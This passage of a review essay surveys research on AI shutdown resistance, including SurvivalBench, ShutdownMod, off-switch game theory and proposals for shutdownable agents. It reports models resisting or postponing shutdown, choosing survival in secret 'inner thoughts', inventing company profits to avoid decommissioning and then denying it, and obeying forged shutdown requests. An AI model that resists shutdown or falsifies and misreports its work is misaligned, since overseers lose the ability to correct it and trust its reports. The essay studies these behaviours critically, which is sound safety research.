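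Critics argue that the original test was ambiguous. The models had an order to finish the problems and a warning about the shutdown script, but no order to let it run. Thorstad cites a follow-up by Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind, who told three leading models that they could comply by continuing to request the next problem. The models then stopped resisting, even when the researchers explained that they would replace the model with a more capable system and then wipe it. A model that valued its survival should have found this explanation more threatening.

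According to TRT World, however, Palisade saw more resistance when it told models that they would never run again. The two findings are hard to reconcile because the DeepMind researchers told the models why they were being shut down as well as that the shutdown was permanent. An experiment could settle this by keeping the reason and the instructions fixed and changing only whether the model would run again.

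Palisade suggests that the resistance comes partly from reinforcement learning on maths and coding problems. This training rewards correct answers, so a model may learn to work around obstacles. If that is right, a survival game with no off switch could teach a similar habit, because it rewards an agent for getting past obstacles to reach food.

### SurvivalBench

In March 2026, *Survive at All Costs* introduced SurvivalBench, a set of 1,000 written dilemmas. The researchers combined 20 fields of work, 10 roles and 5 kinds of crisis, such as a better competitor or the employer's bankruptcy. For each combination, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a scenario with two options. The safe option is lawful and ethical but may end with the AI being shut down. The risky option keeps the AI running at society's expense. Human checkers accepted 84% of the cases, and the researchers corrected the rest.

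Each model had to give "superficial thoughts" for users to see and "true inner thoughts" that nobody would know, and choose an option in each. The researchers tested 20 models three times. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Risky choice shown to users | Risky "inner" choice | Refused to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.9% | 92.7% | 0% |
| Grok 4 | 2.7% | 68.2% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.3% | 56.4% | 0.1% |
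| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3% | 45.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.1% | 25.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.5% | 2.9% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 25.3% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.7% | 0% | 67.9% |

The researchers conclude that most leading models would take risks to survive and hide that they were doing so. But a prompt that asks for a public thought and a secret one encourages the model to make them differ, and a villain with hidden intentions is a familiar character. Qwen3-30B Thinking reversed the pattern, making a ruthless choice in public and a harmless one in private.

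Another result in the paper suggests the format mattered a lot. When the researchers asked for one choice instead of two, Llama 3.1 8B took the risky option 4.1% of the time and Qwen3-8B 8.2%. The researchers acknowledge they have no reliable way to tell what a model really thinks.

The scenarios also favor the risky option. The researchers told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to describe each AI as very beneficial to society, leave out the risky option's later harms and stress that people would rarely detect that choice. A model might therefore choose to stay on because the scenario presents its work as valuable. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, justified one risky choice by saying that it could then keep saving lives.

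Prompts about the task had the largest effect. Qwen3-8B's risky choices rose from 8.2% to 46.4% when it was told that its mission mattered most and that shutdown would make it useless. A message about its value to society raised them only to 14.6%. This fits the instrumental argument, although the first message also used more emotional language.

In a separate experiment, four models each managed a company's accounts in five runs. They were told that the board would decommission them after consecutive losses and that nobody monitored the raw data. All four reported the figures correctly in two profitable years. By the third loss-making year, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.5 had each invented a profit in four of the five runs, and Qwen3-235B had done so in two. When questioned afterwards, all but GLM-4.5 denied having changed the data.

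This is stronger evidence of misconduct than a stated choice, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the threat to the model, because there was no loss to hide in the profitable years. There was no comparison case in which the company lost money but the model faced no threat.

To reduce the risky choices, the researchers adjusted the models' internal activity along the self-preservation direction they had identified. A moderate adjustment cut Qwen3-8B's rate of risky choices from 8.8% to 3.1%. The rates for the other two models fell much less, from 3.7% to 2.5% and from 7.5% to 6.6%. Too strong an adjustment can disrupt a model's output, and Qwen3-8B often repeated itself endlessly at strong settings in the opposite direction.

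*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) applies a similar method to a smaller model that chooses between KEEP and STOP. It cautions that a model's preference for KEEP doesn't show a motive to preserve itself, and the same caution applies to SurvivalBench.

### Results from 2026 models

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models on more ordinary requests to stop. They cut off recordings of agents doing software work partway through, inserted a shutdown request and observed what the model did next. The six kinds of request gave different reasons, such as an emergency elsewhere or a nearly exhausted budget. The agent could check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from its authorised operator.

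Across 63,000 tests, models failed to stop 0.8% of the time on one set of programming tasks (SWE-bench Verified), 3.6% on another (Terminal-Bench 2) and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2. The last column comes from a separate test with 32 unauthorised shutdown requests hidden in files and data, where the correct response was not to stop.

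| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no signature check | Stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

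Much apparent resistance is therefore doubt about who sent the request. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the unsigned requests but always stopped when it could check them. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored a request, but it also obeyed most of the hidden ones. A model that rarely resists is not always safe, since a model that stops for anyone is easy to sabotage.

In the developer sessions, 61% of the failures to stop came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine, so doubt doesn't explain every failure. In one case, Kimi K3 verified a request and then postponed the shutdown because it had finished a fix but not yet submitted it.

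The pattern fits a wish to finish the task better than a wish to survive. A separate model labelled the agents' stated reasons for the failures on Terminal-Bench 2. It attributed 39% of the failures to suspicion of the request, 22% to putting the task first and 5% to being nearly finished. None of the named categories was a desire to keep running. When the signature check was available, agents in all three settings resisted least if the request said that the team had cancelled their task. Cancellation would remove an agent's reason to stay on only if that reason was to finish the task.

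These are still only stated reasons, and many responses included none. The tests also measured only what happened after a request arrived. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that persuaded its operator never to send a request would score as fully compliant.

### The missing test

None of these language models learned in a survival environment. No one appears to have published an experiment that gives a survival-trained agent an off switch and compares it with an agent trained in the same world for another purpose.

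*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes an off-switch environment in which an operator may interrupt an agent on its way to a goal. The agent gets the highest reward by pressing a button that disables the interruption. It earns this reward by reaching the goal and has no needs to meet. In a more recent coin-collecting game that Thorstad describes, standard reinforcement-learning agents often learned to press a button that delayed the end of the run, because this gave them time to collect more coins. In both games, agents have an instrumental reason to stay on.

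*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) comes closer to making survival an end in itself. It fine-tuned language models on answers that treated the model's continued operation as worth preserving, then tested them in 36 new scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar threats. Another model scored the conversations from 1 to 10. One version of the training produced the strongest self-preserving behaviour, including a conversation that scored 8 because the model clearly argued for its own continuation, though it neither refused nor deceived anyone. The models learned this behaviour by imitating text rather than by discovering through experience that survival was beneficial.

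Shutdown resistance can also appear after training that has nothing obvious to do with survival. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for small sets of ordinary-looking training examples that change a model's behaviour elsewhere. The search found 6,575 such sets for eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown. Machine-learning researchers who read the examples identified an induced behaviour in only 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the search looked for such cases, it doesn't show how common they are in practice. Still, an experiment on survival training would need a control group, since a change in shutdown behaviour could have another cause.

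A direct test could train two groups of agents in Craftax, with one group earning a point for each step survived and the other earning points for mining. During training, a light would sometimes signal that the run would end in ten steps, and pulling a lever would cancel the shutdown but use up some food. Researchers could increase the amount of food required until each agent stopped pulling the lever, which would measure how much food it would give up to stay on. They would then repeat the test after all the ore was gone. The mining agents should stop pulling the lever, while the survival-trained agents should continue.

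The researchers would also need to test survival-trained agents that had never met the lever during training, to see whether a habit of avoiding hunger and monsters carries over to an off switch. *Existential Indifference* describes a useful test for language models, in which a model decides whether new software should replace old software, once in the role of the old system and once in the role of the new one. A model that exaggerates the drawbacks of replacement only when it would be replaced is favouring itself.

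### Can the remedies work with a survival reward?

One remedy is to keep agents from learning that interruptions are bad for them. Suppose a robot earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step. The short route takes six steps, but the operator stops the robot there half the time. An eight-step detour passes a button that prevents the operator from stopping it. The short route earns at most 22 points on average and the detour earns 42, so a robot that learns from its actual results will learn to press the button.

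Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates what each action is worth if the robot then acts as well as it can. It can therefore separate the operator's interventions from the robot's own choices, and it values the short route at 44 points. Orseau and Armstrong (2016) called agents that learn this way *safely interruptible*, meaning that they learn neither to seek nor to avoid interruptions.

This can work with a survival reward, but only if engineers keep interruptions out of what the agent learns about the world. If the software records a shutdown as a death, Q-learning will learn to avoid it like any other death. A long pause causes a similar problem if the software records it as a single step in which the battery falls from 60 to 20. The method also does little about agents that can foresee shutdown without having experienced it, including any language model trained on text about off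 switches.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, propose making a robot uncertain about what people want. Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of helping a person by 10 points and a 40% chance of harming them by 10. Going ahead regardless is worth 2 points on average. If the robot leaves its off switch working, the person will allow a good plan and stop a bad one, which raises the average to 6, so the robot does better by letting the person decide. A robot that was certain its plan was good would gain nothing by leaving the switch working, and would lose points whenever the person pressed it by mistake.

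A survival reward can cancel this gain. If the robot also earns *s* points for staying on, disabling the switch is worth 2 + *s*, while leaving it alone is worth 6 + 0.6*s*. The robot therefore does better to disable the switch when *s* is above 10. At the 90.4 points calculated earlier, disabling it is worth 92.4 and leaving it alone is worth 60.2. The robot still learns from the person's decision, but it now has a reason to stay on that doesn't depend on the person's judgement. A survival reward is compatible with deferring to that judgement if the robot values its survival only as far as people do, so that survival is again a means rather than an end in itself.

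*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes an agent that has preferences only between runs of the same length. It prefers a ten-step run with five coins to one with two, but has no preference between a ten-step run and a hundred-step run. Thornley argues that under some further conditions, such an agent works as well as it can while ignoring how likely each length is. It should therefore not spend resources to delay its shutdown, as *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* also argues.

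Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, train agents towards this with a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length. They measure success partly by *neutrality*,

N = −Σ P(*l*) log₂ P(*l*)

where P(*l*) is the probability that a run has length *l*. An agent that chooses equally often between a short and a long run scores 1 bit, while one that chooses the long run 90% of the time scores 0.47. The other measure, *usefulness*, compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a run of that length. According to Thorstad, the trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures in small grid worlds.

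Thorstad objects that this reduces performance too much. If a short run offers one coin and a long run nine, an ordinary agent learns to choose the long run and collects nine. A neutral agent averages five, yet it gets a perfect usefulness score because it always collects as many coins as the chosen length allows. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues recognise this difference.

Rewarding an agent for every step it survives favors longer runs, which directly contradicts Thornley's proposal. If starvation counts as the end of a run, a forager that is neutral about run length wouldn't eat to stay alive. It would eat only if a meal improved a run of a given length.

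Designers could avoid this by ending a run only when the operator shuts the forager down. They could then score the forager on how well it met its needs until then, as a share of the best possible result. A forager that stayed well fed for ten steps before shutdown would score as highly as one that stayed well fed for a hundred, but one that starved at step five would score badly whether shutdown came after ten steps or a hundred. The forager would therefore have a reason to find food but no reason to prevent shutdown.

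This is probably the most promising way to combine survival training with shutdown, but nobody seems to have tried it. It requires the agent to tell a shutdown from the other ways it can stop running. When the owner of an agent like those in OpenLife stops paying its allowance, the agent runs out of money, which is both starvation and a decision to switch it off.
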